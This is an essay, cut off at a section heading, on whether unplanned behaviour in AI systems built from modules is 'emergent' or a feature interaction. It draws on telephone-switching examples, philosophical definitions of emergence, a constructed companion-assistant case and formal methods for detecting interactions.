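# Emergent behaviour or feature interaction? Classifying, detecting and testing surprises in AI systems built from modules

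## Features, components and the question of emergence

A feature interaction occurs when the presence of one feature in a system changes the behaviour of another. Telephone engineers recognised this as a distinct problem at the end of the 1980s, as Bredereke recounts in *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements* (2002), and software engineers have since found it in cars, smart homes and blogging software. Emergent behaviour, a term from the study of complex systems, is behaviour of a whole that is hard to work out from its parts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives ant colonies and market prices as examples. Developers now assemble many AI products from separately designed parts, and they often call unplanned behaviour in the assembled product "emergent". That may be the right word, or it may be a grand name for an interaction between two parts, which is a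 familiar kind of fault with some known remedies.

### Features and specifications

A component, or module, is a separately designed part of a system with its own inputs, outputs and intended job. A feature is a unit of functionality that someone adds to a system that already works. In *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*, Braithwaite and Atlee distinguish a service, such as ordinary telephone service, which works on its own, from a feature, such as call waiting, which needs a service to work. Different developers usually add a product's features at different times and test each one alone or with the basic service, which Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) describe in *Feature Interaction* as the usual practice in telecommunications.

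*FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) writes a system built from a base and feature modules as B + F1 + F2 + F3 + …, where B is the base, each F is a feature module, and the plus sign stands for whatever operation combines them. Most of the difficulty is in combining the modules. Developers describe each feature with some care, but combining the features implicitly introduces interactions between them.

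A specification describes what a component must do, so people can use it to judge whether an output is right or wrong. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) uses tax software to show why specifications are useful. One module computes a person's income, another computes the deductions, and a third writes out the return. If the deductions are wrong because the income figure was wrong, the deductions module correctly processed the number it received, and the fault is clearly in the income module. In principle, if every module meets its specification, the whole program does too.

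Machine-learned components rarely come with a specification. Nobody can write down what makes a caption for a photograph correct, and Kästner and colleagues point out that this is why engineers use machine learning for the job. Developers instead measure how often the output is good enough on a sample of inputs, and for some hard problems they would be happy with 30% of outputs meeting that standard. This is a sensible way to judge one component, but it gives no rule for working out the composite behaviour, meaning the behaviour of the assembled system.

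### Two features and one busy line

Call waiting alerts a subscriber who is already on the phone to a second call and lets them put the first caller on hold to answer it. Call forwarding when busy sends any call that reaches an engaged line to another number. If a subscriber has both features, a second call that arrives during a conversation triggers both.

If the exchange forwards the call, call waiting has failed to do its job, and if it sounds the call-waiting tone, call forwarding has failed. Calder and colleagues note that the subscriber's expectations go unmet either way. A programmer would not find a bug in either feature, because each follows its own specification. The conflict arises because both specifications define what should happen when a call arrives on a busy line.

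The obvious repair is a priority rule. In Zave's version, every feature for handling a busy line has a priority, and the exchange applies only the highest-ranking one that the subscriber has switched on. This settles what happens to the call, but it makes the description of the lower-ranking feature false, because that feature no longer acts every time the line is busy, as described.

Ordering does not always help, either. Bredereke describes parents who use call screening to block certain numbers from the family phone. Their teenager sets a blocked number as the forwarding target, dials home, and gets through, because the exchange checks the screening list before it forwards the call. Reversing the order creates a different problem. A subscriber who has blocked long-distance calls and then forwards the phone to a friend in the next town will receive no calls, because the exchange treats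 each forwarded call as a blocked long-distance call.

Feature interaction is not bad in itself. Zave complains that most of the literature assumes it is, and offers a counterexample. Bob keeps a directory of nicknames for speed dialling, and when his friend Alice rings, his phone uses the same directory to show "Alice" instead of her number. The trouble comes mostly from interactions that the designers did not foresee, whether or not they could have.

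Once telephone exchanges ran on software, they soon had too many combinations of features for anyone to foresee. In the older electromechanical exchanges, copper wiring determined how calls were handled, so adding a service often meant extensive rewiring. Bell Laboratories' No. 1 Electronic Switching System, which went into service in Succasunna, New Jersey, in May 1965, stored its logic as a program on plug-in memory cards, and engineers could change a logical operation by changing a card. Bell Laboratories Record (1965), the laboratory's magazine, promised that operators could add features "almost without limit" and reported that 200 customers were already trying five optional services, including a forerunner of call forwarding.

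According to Bredereke, a telephone switching system had hundreds of features by 2002. A hundred optional features make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, without counting the different orders in which the features can act or the different features that the people at the two ends of a call may subscribe to. Calder and colleagues concluded that neither manual inspection nor simple testing could keep up.

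### A companion assistant

A modular AI system usually has a large language model at its centre, which generates text from the text it receives. The survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) calls the ordinary software around the model an orchestration system. This software manages the memory, the tools and the order of the steps. The model retains nothing between requests, so any continuity the user notices comes from outside it, mainly from a memory component that stores records of past exchanges and adds some of them to the model's input.

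This arrangement is a loop. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) writes it as a pair of equations. Leaving out the terms for goals and feedback, they are:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ))

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ)

In the first line, the system's action at step t depends on the current input x and on whatever the reading operation R fetches from the memory M. In the second, the updating operation U then changes the memory based on that input and action. What the system does at one step becomes part of what it reads later, so one bad entry can affect many later steps. A loop like this can take days to go wrong, whereas call waiting and call forwarding conflict within a single call.

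Companion assistants, which people use more for company than for tasks, often include a component that tracks emotion. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling*, built a companion assistant called Auri and studied it for 21 days with 96 participants. Auri maintains numbers for energy, positive or negative feeling, and arousal. These influence its next activity and add labels such as "tired" to the language model's prompt, and the outcome then feeds back into the numbers. The designers intended this loop, and they report that users found the agent more natural and coherent.

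*Emotional RAG* (Huang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) connected emotion to memory. Its system scores each incoming question from 1 to 10 on eight emotions, does the same for every stored memory, and fetches the ten memories that best match the question in meaning and emotion together. The idea comes from a psychological theory that people recall events more easily when they are in the same mood as when the events happened. The researchers tested the design by giving personality questionnaires to simulated characters and checking the answers against the characters' established types. With one of three language models, on one set of 32 characters, the share of characters whose full type came out right rose from 34% to 47%; with another model it fell slightly. This is a reasonable test of whether a character stays in character, but it would not show what happens to a real user's conversations over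 several weeks.

The example that follows is constructed and describes no real product, though each of its parts resembles something in this literature. A companion assistant has three components:

- A mood tracker reads the recent conversation, the user's messages and the assistant's alike, and gives it a score from gloomy to cheerful.
- A memory stores a summary of each exchange together with its mood score, and retrieves the entries that match the current mood.
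- A language model receives the user's message, the mood score and the retrieved entries, and writes the reply.

Each component passes its own tests. The tracker's scores agree with those of human raters on a set of sample conversations. The memory returns entries that fit a given mood. Given a message, a score and some entries, the language model writes replies that reviewers find relevant and kind. During the first few days the user mentions, among other things, a dog that died in the spring and a quarrel with a brother. On the ninth day the user writes that it is raining and the train was late, and the reply brings up the dog. The next day the assistant brings up the brother. The user had asked about neither, and the assistant keeps raising subjects like these.

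"Unprompted" here means only that the user did not raise the subject. If the assistant had sent the first message of the day, another component would be involved. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) explains that when a companion appears to write first, a separate scheduling system has been set off by a timer or some other trigger and has instructed the model to write a greeting. A user may well take such a message as a sign that the assistant has been thinking of them, but a developer looking for its cause should check the scheduling system.

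### Two descriptions of one fault

The developers of this assistant could call its gloom an emergent property, because nobody wrote a rule about old sorrows and no component produces the behaviour by itself. The developer blog post molroo's *Persona World*, about simulated characters with an emotion module, makes a similar claim: "the most interesting part isn't what we built. It's what emerged." In that system, characters who receive positive interactions drift towards positive actions. This is more or less what one would expect when characters' emotional state helps to choose their actions.

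Or the developers could call it a feature interaction that nobody checked, in which every step is correct by its component's own test. A message about rain and a late train gets a slightly low mood score, so the memory returns sad entries. The model has been asked to use what it receives, so it writes about the dog. That reply becomes part of the conversation, which lowers the next score and gives the memory another sad entry to retrieve.

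This is a guess, and the developers would have to check it. The model might focus on sad material whenever its input contains any, even when the score is cheerful. The tracker might score every short message as gloomy. It does look suspicious that the tracker scores the assistant's own words along with the user's. *ZifaMem* (2026), a memory system for companions, has an estimator that keeps the user's feelings separate from the companion's own state. *Deco* (2026) describes a companion that sends unprompted messages only when its simulated mood is positive or neutral. Neither precaution would necessarily fix the constructed assistant, but both show that designers can consider a connection between mood and output before release.

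How the developers describe the gloom affects where they look for its cause. If they believe it belongs to the system as a whole, they will probably run the whole system for a long time and watch. If they suspect an interaction, they will read the logs of what the tracker passed to the memory and what the memory passed to the model, then switch off one of the connections.

The choice of label also affects who has to answer for the result. If three teams each produce a clean test report, calling the failure "emergent" excuses all of them and whoever put the parts together, while calling it "an interaction nobody checked" implies that whoever put the parts together is responsible. Blame is still harder to assign in an AI system than in the tax program. Kästner and colleagues discuss an image-captioning system, first studied by Nushi and others, that produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake"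 for a picture with no blender in it. A detector had reported a blender with low confidence, a language model had made a sentence out of it, and a ranking component had picked that sentence out of 500. All three contributed to the error, but none was plainly at fault, because none had broken a specification.

It also matters which test would have caught the fault. Kästner and colleagues describe two plugins for the blogging software WordPress, one that replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast and one that turns ":]" into a smiley. Each works alone, but together they can mangle the tag. A test that the weather tag displays correctly whatever other plugins are running would fail as soon as someone installed the smiley plugin. The equivalent test for the companion would send a neutral message to the assembled assistant and check that the reply doesn't bring up old griefs. The assistant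 would pass on the first day, so somebody would have had to think of running the test again after a week of conversation to catch the fault.

A surprising behaviour may be both a feature interaction and an emergent property. Kästner and colleagues treat the two terms as names that two engineering communities gave to much the same thing, which is right on some definitions of emergence. Calling a behaviour emergent does harm only if the developers accept the label as an explanation and stop reading the logs.

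### Other uses of the same words

In statistics and machine learning, a "feature" is an input variable, and a feature interaction occurs between the inputs of a single model. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) gives the example of the phrase "not good", where the two words together signal a negative opinion that neither signals alone. The simplest such model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁x₂, where the first two terms are the separate effects of the two inputs and the last is their interaction, the part of the result that depends on both at once. The companion's mood tracker may contain thousands of these interactions and depends on them to interpret sentences correctly. They lie inside one component and would exist even without the memory. From here on, "feature interaction" has the engineers' meaning.

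Researchers use "emergent abilities" in a different sense, for skills that appear suddenly and unpredictably as language models grow. CSET cites three-digit addition as an example, though some researchers dispute that the jumps are real. That research compares a smaller model with a larger one, whereas the companion assistant case compares the same three components apart and together. The assistant's language model does not grow between the first day and the ninth.

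## What would make a behaviour emergent: the competing definitions

The philosopher G. H. Lewes coined the term "emergence" in 1875. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he contrasted emergent effects with resultant ones, which can be calculated by adding or subtracting the causes that act together, as with weights. Some researchers still use a definition nearly as simple. *Emergent Behavior in Cybersecurity* (Xu, 2015) treats a security property as emergent if none of the system's lower-level components has it.

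By that standard the companion assistant's gloom is emergent, because no single component keeps bringing up a dead dog. But so is almost everything else about the assistant, including its ability to resume last week's conversation. The philosopher Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, rejects the definition as too broad, because filing cabinets and decks of cards also have properties that their parts lack. More careful definitions are meant to cover fewer cases, but they don't all cover the same ones.

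### Strong and weak emergence

Chalmers (2006), in *Strong and weak emergence*, separates two concepts that people often confuse and calls it "vital to keep them separate". A high-level phenomenon is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. It is weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected, given the principles that govern the lower level.

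Chalmers knows of only one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness. The companion's gloom is certainly not another, because anyone who had the code, the language model's weights, every message and every random number the system drew could recompute each of its replies. The developers may be unable to do this, for instance because they rent the language model from another company, but only because they lack some of that information.

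Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and defines the weak kind more strictly. Suppose a system consists of many small parts, and a rule D, the microdynamic, determines how their states change from one moment to the next. A large-scale state P of the system is weakly emergent if P can be derived from D and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation. The external conditions are the starting state and any later input from outside, including chance events. Simulating the system means applying D repeatedly and checking whether P has appeared.

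Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. One starting pattern, the R pentomino, has just five living cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run it. The pattern throws off debris for 1,103 steps and then settles down in an area of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau has no proof that a shortcut is impossible for this pattern, and relies on nobody having found one. For the game as a whole, there is a proof that no procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it ever becomes stable, because one can build a universal computer out of Life patterns.

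The conflict between call waiting and call forwarding is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because anyone who reads the descriptions of the two features side by side can deduce it without placing a call.

The definition still covers a great deal. Bedau says that a bread knife's power to slice a loaf may well be weakly emergent from its molecules. He accepts this result because weak emergence is "the rule rather than the exception" and only some cases of it are interesting. This breadth is a problem when the definition is applied to a system built around a language model. Nobody knows how to derive a language model's reply to a given message except by running the model, so nearly all its replies would count as weakly emergent, including the good ones.

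### Surprise as a test

Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike behaviour in software and robots, used the word "emergent" so freely in the 1990s that some of them became embarrassed by it. When a bank's accounting program does something odd, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), observe, the programmer sighs and starts debugging. When a population of simulated creatures does something odd, researchers may write it up as emergent behaviour and move on without looking for the cause. Their remedy is a test with three conditions, modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence:

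- **Design.** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language L1.
- **Observation.** An observer who is fully aware of the design describes the behaviour of the running system as a whole, in a language L2.
- **Surprise.** L1 and L2 are different, and the causal link between them is not obvious to the observer, who therefore feels surprise.

Because the observer has to know the design, a user's surprise at the companion would not count. The surprise also has to last. Simulated birds that follow three steering rules (avoid crowding, match neighbours' heading, stay near them) flock convincingly and flow around obstacles. Ronald and colleagues think this was clearly emergent in 1987, when it was new, but might no longer have passed the test by the time they wrote, because the technique had become routine in computer graphics.

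A wall-following robot is closer to the companion assistant. It has one behaviour module that avoids obstacles and another that seeks walls, and together they make it travel alongside a wall. Luc Steels, who described the robot, called this emergent because neither module uses the category "equal distance from the wall". Ronald and colleagues say it isn't emergent, because anyone who knows the two modules can readily work out what the robot will do. They agree with Steels on the facts about the robot and differ only over the definition of emergence.

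In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) found a practical use for the test. They imagine an engineer who evolves a cleaning robot by a process resembling natural selection. The robot picks up 72% of the rubbish on an office floor, and the engineer cannot fully explain how. They call this "unsurprising surprise", a gap in understanding that the engineer expects and tries to keep within bounds. Neural networks that recognise handwriting also pass the emergence test, and by the same reasoning so would a language model. Ronald and Sipper propose that a company should stringently review its testing of any product with a component that passes the test before releasing it. That seems right. Calling something emergent would then create work for the developers, which reverses the label's usual effect.

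### Kinds of feedback

*Types and Forms of Emergence* (Fromm, 2005) sorts emergence by the kind of feedback in the system. Type I has no feedback from the whole to the parts. It includes the intended function of an ordinary machine or program, which Fromm counts as emergent even though it is planned and predictable. In type II, the behaviour of the parts produces a larger pattern, which then influences the parts. Negative feedback makes the pattern stable (type IIa), as in a flock of birds. Positive feedback amplifies small changes and produces bubbles, fads and crashes (type IIb). Type III combines several feedbacks, as real stock markets do, and its results are chaotic or unpredictable. Type IV is strong emergence, and Fromm's examples are life and culture. Fromm uses the term to mean that the lower-level laws are of no practical use for working out what happens at the higher level, because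 there are too many possible combinations, and insists that no magic is involved.

Fromm's classification covers clocks, flocks and the origin of life, so it does not help much in deciding whether a behaviour is emergent. The type it assigns is more informative. If the companion's gloomy replies lower the mood score and the lower score brings back more sad memories, the feedback is positive and the case is type IIb. If the tracker scores every short message as gloomy, there need be no feedback loop, and the case is type I. The developers would therefore have to diagnose the fault before they could classify it. Fromm also had systems of many similar agents in mind, and treating three components and a conversation as a group with its members is a stretch.

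### New concepts, and a deadlock

In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues define emergence in terms of the system alone, so it does not matter whether a phenomenon surprises an observer or has been explained. They study independent computer-controlled systems that engineers link together to provide a service none of them offers alone. They call a phenomenon of the whole emergent if and only if it is of a new kind compared with the non-relational phenomena of the parts, meaning what each part is or does in isolation. It is of a new kind if the concepts needed to explain it cannot be found among the isolated parts. Otherwise, they call it resultant.

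Their clearest example is a seat reservation system with two locks, one for the money and one for the seat. Only one process can hold a lock at a time, and any other process that wants it must wait for the holder to release it. Processes of type A take the money lock and then the seat lock. Processes of type B take them in the opposite order. Any finite number of type A processes can run together indefinitely without trouble, and so can any number of type B. When the two types run together, this can happen:

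1. A process of type A takes the money lock.
2. Before it reaches for the seat lock, a process of type B takes the seat lock.
3. The first process now waits for the seat lock and the second for the money lock. Neither will release what it holds until it gets the other lock, so both wait for ever.

Programmers call this a deadlock. It puzzled them when computers first ran several programs at once, but they had fully explained it by about 1970. Kopetz and colleagues still classify it as emergent, because the concept of halting for ever does not apply to a single process running alone. They also point to what they call downward causation, in which the system of processes as a whole constrains what each process can do.

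Deadlock is also a feature interaction in the simplest sense, because each type of process works until the other joins it. A standard repair is to make every process take the locks in the same order.

Kopetz and colleagues describe deadlock as unpredictable even in theory, because when two processes request a lock at exactly the same moment, nobody can predict which will get it. This is true of any particular run, but a programmer who compares the order of the locks in the two programs can predict that the system will sometimes halt, which is the prediction that matters for design. Their claim of novelty is also open to question. Each process already contains an instruction to wait, and one might well describe a deadlock as waiting that never ends. On that description, the concept was already present and deadlock is resultant.

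Kopetz and colleagues suspect that emergent phenomena are especially likely where the parts shape the whole, which in turn constrains them. In one of their examples, a serious fault in a factory sets off a shower of alarms, which slows the network. Senders that receive no acknowledgement in time resend their messages, which slows the network further until it collapses. Kopetz and colleagues also warn of hidden channels, flows of information that the sender does not know about and the designers have not modelled. The companion assistant may have one even if its developers stop the mood tracker from reading the assistant's own replies. A user saddened by those replies may write sadder messages, which the tracker will read. This loop runs through the user, so a diagram of the software would not show it.

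### Emergence as ignorance

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, came to a different conclusion in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides he prepared with help from Kopetz. He suspects that in engineering the idea of emergence is "more glitter than substance". In his view, weak emergence reflects the weakness of our current theories. Qualities are emergent until somebody learns how to explain them, and after that they are resultant. Traffic jams look emergent if a theory covers only single cars, but the theory can explain them once it includes the rule that in heavy traffic faster cars cannot overtake slower ones and have to brake. By this reasoning, deadlock stopped being emergent in about 1970, when people learned how to explain it.

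Rushby is more interested in how a system can fail when engineers have verified all its components, and gives two answers. One is an *unanticipated requirement*. The engineers check that the system has properties P, Q and R, but it fails because it lacks a property S that nobody thought to check. S is easy to miss when it is stated in terms of the whole system. Rushby takes an example from Black and Koopman, in which the main safety goal for a self-driving car might be to avoid collisions, but the concept of a collision does not apply to the brakes, steering or accelerator individually.

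The other answer is an *unanticipated interaction*. In the notation of formal verification, where ‖ means "running together with" and ⊢ means "provably delivers", it looks like this:

A‖B ⊢ P

A‖C ⊢ Q

A‖B‖C ⊬ P

Components A and B deliver P, and A and C deliver Q. When all three run together, P no longer follows, because C affects how A and B work together. C may still be doing everything Q requires. Rushby adds that this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines.

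In the companion assistant, let A be the language model, B the mood tracker and C the memory. P is the property that the tone of a reply suits the user's message, and Q is the property that the assistant gets facts about the user's past right. The model and the tracker can deliver P in every test, and the model and the memory can deliver Q. Put all three together and a remark about the rain gets a reply about a dead dog, although the facts about the dog are correct. (The developers have only test results where Rushby has proofs, so they were less sure of P to begin with.)

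The same episode may involve an unanticipated requirement. Perhaps nobody wrote down that the assistant should not bring up a bereavement unless the user does. In that case, the developers could have run the assembled system for a month, read every reply about the dog and passed them all as accurate and kind. Testing more combinations would not have helped until somebody stated that requirement.

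Rushby attributes both kinds of failure to not knowing which requirements will matter, everything a component can do, or how components can affect one another. The slides list feature interaction in telephone systems as an example of emergent misbehaviour, alongside a mid-air collision and cases from Jeff Mogul's catalogue of misbehaving computer systems.

### The definitions applied to the companion

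The table is based on the developers' guess that the gloom comes from a loop between the mood score, the memory and the replies.

| Definition | What decides the matter | Is the gloom emergent? |
|---|---|---|
| Xu | Whether any component has the property | Yes |
| Chalmers, strong | Whether one could deduce it in principle | No |
| Chalmers, weak | Whether it is unexpected, given the principles of the lower level | Yes for the team that released it; no for someone who had thought about the loop |
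| Bedau | Whether one can derive it only by simulation | No for the fact that the mood could slide; yes, as far as anyone knows, for the dog on the ninth day |
| Ronald and colleagues | Whether it still surprises someone who knows the design | Perhaps at first; probably not once the developers have traced the loop |
| Fromm | The kind of feedback | Yes, type IIb |
| Kopetz and colleagues | Whether explaining it takes concepts foreign to the isolated parts | Probably yes for the slide over many days; no for a single sad reply |
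| Rushby | Whether anyone can explain it yet | Yes until the developers read the logs, then no |

Some of these verdicts depend on how one describes the behaviour. "The reply mentions a sad entry from memory" uses only terms that already describe the components, while "The assistant has become preoccupied with the user's losses" goes beyond those terms and describes a pattern over many days that no single component could show by itself. Developers who disagree about whether the gloom is emergent may be describing it differently.

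### A fact about the system or about the observer?

Bedau treats emergence as a fact about the system, as do Kopetz and colleagues. Bedau says explicitly that the definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them, and that even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to simulate. For Rushby, and for Ronald and colleagues, emergence depends on what people know. Chalmers takes the same view in a 1990 note appended to the 2002 text: "Emergence is a psychological property. It is not a metaphysical absolute." One of his examples is an operating system that begins to overload at around 35 users, although the number 35 appears nowhere in its design. He suggests that a property is emergent if it is interesting and was not among the designer's goals.

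The two positions can be compared by keeping the system fixed and changing what people know about it. The flocking program has the same three rules as in 1987, and the code of a deadlocked reservation system does not change when somebody explains the deadlock. If emergence depends on the observer, both cases were emergent and have since stopped being so. That sounds odd as a claim about the systems, but it makes sense as a claim about what programmers understand. For Kopetz and colleagues, explaining the deadlock doesn't change whether it is emergent. For Bedau, the behaviour remains weakly emergent if the explanation consists of a simulation. If somebody finds a shortcut that avoids simulation, the behaviour was never weakly emergent and people were mistaken about it.

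Both objective definitions still depend partly on the observer. *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, which defends a metaphysical reading of Bedau, reports an objection by Jessica Wilson and others that a definition based on what one cannot derive can only be about knowledge. The objection seems too strong for the Game of Life, where the proof about universal computers holds regardless of what anyone knows. It has more force against claims about particular cases, such as the R pentomino or the companion, where the only evidence is that nobody has found a shortcut. The definition from Kopetz and colleagues depends on the observer's vocabulary. They acknowledge that people choose levels of description to suit their purposes, and the deadlock example shows that the classification can depend on whether "waiting" and "waiting for ever" are one concept or two.

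Developers can avoid the vocabulary problem by agreeing in advance that the components' vocabulary consists of the terms in their interface documents and test reports. They can then ask whether those terms are enough to state the fault. Two engineers can check the answer, and it will not change when somebody reads the logs. Whether the team foresaw the fault is equally easy to check, but that is a question about the team. Much of the dispute over emergence comes from using the same word to answer both questions.

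### One phenomenon under two names

Kästner and colleagues treat "feature interaction" and "emergent behaviour" as two names for much the same thing. They add that one can usually blame a weak specification that did not anticipate the interaction, though they think the problem is much bigger than that. *What Is a System?* (2026), a paper on systems theory, takes a similar position. In its framework, emergence covers regularities that are not explicit in the description of a system's interactions but can be seen in the resulting structure or behaviour. Under this definition, emergence adds nothing to the model beyond those interactions.

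This works well with the looser definitions, including Rushby's, but fails with the stricter ones. The busy-line conflict is a standard example of feature interaction, but one can deduce it from the descriptions of the two features and state it in the terms those descriptions use, so neither Bedau nor Kopetz and colleagues would have reason to call it emergent. The growth of the R pentomino is weakly emergent, but it is not a feature interaction, because the cells of the Game of Life are all alike and nobody added one of them as a feature. Deadlock, as Kopetz and colleagues see it, belongs in both categories.

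*Looking back and forward* (2024), a retrospective on software engineering for systems of systems, presents emergent behaviour differently, as unexpected though possibly deducible. It treats such behaviour as distinguishing systems of systems from traditional systems, whose behaviour it describes as the sum of their components' behaviour. But a telephone exchange is a traditional system, and since at least the 1980s its behaviour has not been simply the sum of its features' behaviour.

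### Classifying a behaviour on four axes

Since one label cannot convey all this information, it is more useful to answer four questions separately. Did the designers foresee the behaviour? Has anyone explained it? Can it be described in the components' own terms? Does anyone want it? Kopetz and colleagues already use the first and last of these when they sort emergent behaviour into expected or unexpected and beneficial or detrimental. They regard unexpected and detrimental behaviour as the problematic case. In their view, design should aim to move such behaviour into the expected category, as has already happened with deadlock, so that engineers can guard against it.

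| Behaviour | Foreseen | Explained | Describable in component terms | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call waiting against call forwarding, today | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deadlock when programmers first met it | No | No | Arguable | No |
| Deadlock today | Yes | Yes | Arguable | No |
| The evolved robot's success at cleaning | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The companion's gloom, on the ninth day | No | No | Arguable | No |
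| The companion's gloom, once the developers have traced it | No | Yes | Arguable | No |

The answers can vary independently. The engineer who evolved the cleaning robot expected it to clean but could not explain how it did. When the companion's developers trace the gloom to its cause, only the "explained" column changes, because they still did not foresee the fault, although the explanation should help them foresee the next one. The "explained" answer is worth dating because it can change.

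Each column also affects what to do next. A fault that nobody foresaw points to a gap in the earlier analysis or testing, which may have missed other faults too. If nobody has explained the fault, someone needs to read the logs, even if the first repair seems to work. If the fault cannot be described in the components' own terms, no test of a single component could have detected it, and somebody has to write a requirement for the assembled system.

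The last column depends on who is judging. The companion's developers would presumably mark its talk of the dog as unwanted, but some users might be glad that it remembered.

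## Specifications and formal models: finding interactions on paper

Nobody can compare the descriptions of hundreds of telephone features by hand, so in the early 1990s researchers began trying to automate the comparison. Engineers would describe each feature in logic or as a precise diagram, and a program would search the descriptions for conflicts before anyone built the system. The approach had some success on small sets of well-described telephone features. Whether it helps with components that learn their behaviour from data depends on how much of that behaviour anyone can write down.

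### A definition in logic

Calder and colleagues give a definition that many of these methods share. Write F₁ ⊨ φ₁ for "feature F₁ satisfies property φ₁", and F₁ ⊕ F₂ for the two features combined in one system. The features interact if

F₁ ⊨ φ₁ and F₂ ⊨ φ₂, but F₁ ⊕ F₂ ⊭ φ₁ ∧ φ₂

where ∧ means "and" and ⊭ means "does not satisfy". In words, each feature does its job when the other is absent, and at least one of them fails when both are present. This is close to Rushby's unanticipated interaction, with the basic telephone service in the role of component A. It is narrower than the everyday meaning of feature interaction, because a change that breaks no property, such as Bob's phone showing "Alice" instead of a number, does not count.

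Calder and colleagues' example has three telephone users. A subscribes to originating call screening, which blocks A's outgoing calls to the numbers on a list, and C is on the list. B subscribes to call forwarding when busy and has chosen C as the target. One can write the two properties like this:

- φ₁: no call that A makes ends in a connection to C.
- φ₂: every call that reaches B's line while it is busy goes to C.

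The derivation then runs as follows.

1. With screening alone, A dials C and the exchange refuses the call. If A dials B while B is busy, A hears the busy tone. No call from A reaches C, so φ₁ holds.
2. With forwarding alone, somebody dials B while B is busy and the exchange sends the call to C, so φ₂ holds.
3. With both features, A dials B, who is on the phone. The exchange looks for B on A's list, does not find it, and lets the call through.
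4. The call arrives at B's busy line and the exchange forwards it to C, who answers. φ₂ holds and φ₁ fails.
5. Suppose the engineers make the exchange check A's list again after forwarding. It now refuses the call, so φ₁ holds and φ₂ fails.

In this situation φ₁ rules out the connection that φ₂ requires, so no way of combining the features can satisfy both. The engineers have to weaken one of the properties. Some interactions are easier to repair. For example, the two WordPress plugins that mangle the weather tag both work if the weather plugin always runs first.

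The result also depends on the wording of φ₁. Suppose the screening team had written "if A dials C, the exchange refuses the call", which fairly describes what their code does. A dialled B in step 4, so this version of φ₁ holds. φ₂ holds too, so by the definition there is no interaction, even though A is still talking to C.

### Three families of methods

Calder and colleagues sort the formal methods into three families by what the engineers write down. In the first, they write only properties, and a program checks whether all of them can be true together. In the second, they write only behaviour, usually as automata, which are sets of states with rules for moving between them. The program looks for general signs of trouble, such as a deadlock, an endless loop, or a point where the description allows two different next steps (non-determinism). In the third, they write both, and a program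 such as a model checker searches the states that the combined automaton can reach for one where a property fails.

A conflict from Zave helps show the difference. Call ASAP is a feature that waits until two phones are idle and then rings both. Alice and Bob each activate it to reach the other while Alice is on another call. When she hangs up, both copies start at once, and neither can secure both phones. Each then sets a timer and tries again at about the same moment as the other. They can go on failing indefinitely, although both phones are idle between attempts.

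| Conflict | Properties only | Behaviour only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call waiting and call forwarding | Finds it: the two statements about the second call contradict each other | Finds it: one event allows two next steps | Finds it |
| Call screening and call forwarding | Finds it if φ₁ covers forwarded calls | Misses it: the exchange does one definite thing at every step | Finds it if φ₁ covers forwarded calls |
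| Two copies of Call ASAP | Misses it: a single call between Alice and Bob would satisfy both statements | Finds it as an endless loop, if the model includes the timers | Finds it if the model includes the timers and somebody wrote that the call must eventually go through |

Calder and colleagues think the behaviour-only methods are possibly the best suited to finding interactions that nobody predicted, because the signs of trouble are the same for every feature. But these methods miss unwanted behaviour that is orderly, such as an unwanted call that goes smoothly from A to C.

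Writing the descriptions is useful even before a program reads them. Many researchers in the review reported that formal notation forced them to settle ambiguous points. Calder and colleagues quote two of them, Hoover and Rochefort, who regard initial "accidental" correctness as a major cause of feature interactions. A feature may work for years because of an unwritten assumption, such as that a call has only two parties, and then fail when a new feature makes that assumption false. Zave lists using two-party protocols for larger groups as a common cause of feature interactions.

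### Why the analysis is hard

Each added feature or user multiplies the number of possible states. If each of four telephones can be in 20 states, the whole system can be in up to 20⁴, or 160,000. Adding a second feature with ten states on each phone raises that to 1.6 billion. Du Bousquet (1999), in *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking*, tried a model checker on twelve pairs of features with four users. Even the simplest pairs had more than 2,000 states, and for four pairs the program ran out of memory or time before it could build its model. The computer had 128 megabytes of memory, so a modern one would do better, but a few more features would exceed its limits too.

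False alarms come from descriptions at the wrong level of detail. If engineers include too much, the program reports conflicts between incidental details of the description. If they include too little, they fail to specify what a feature leaves unchanged, a difficulty logicians call the frame problem. For example, a description of call forwarding that omits billing allows a model in which forwarded calls are free.

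The third obstacle, which is peculiar to features, is that they are often meant to change the service they extend. In the description of the basic telephone service, a caller who reaches a busy line hears the busy tone, and call forwarding is designed to make that statement false. Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that anything provable from a set of statements remains provable after more are added. If engineers add the description of call forwarding to that of the basic service, they therefore get a contradiction, and a program would report that nearly every useful feature conflicts with the basic service.

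Calder and colleagues single out R. J. Hall's remedy for false alarms. It divides each feature's description into a foreground, which is the feature's purpose, and a background, which the feature inherits from the basic service. When one feature's foreground disturbs only another's background, engineers can dismiss the reported interaction as spurious. This removes many false alarms, but someone has to separate foreground from background for every feature.

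### The benchmark and the contests

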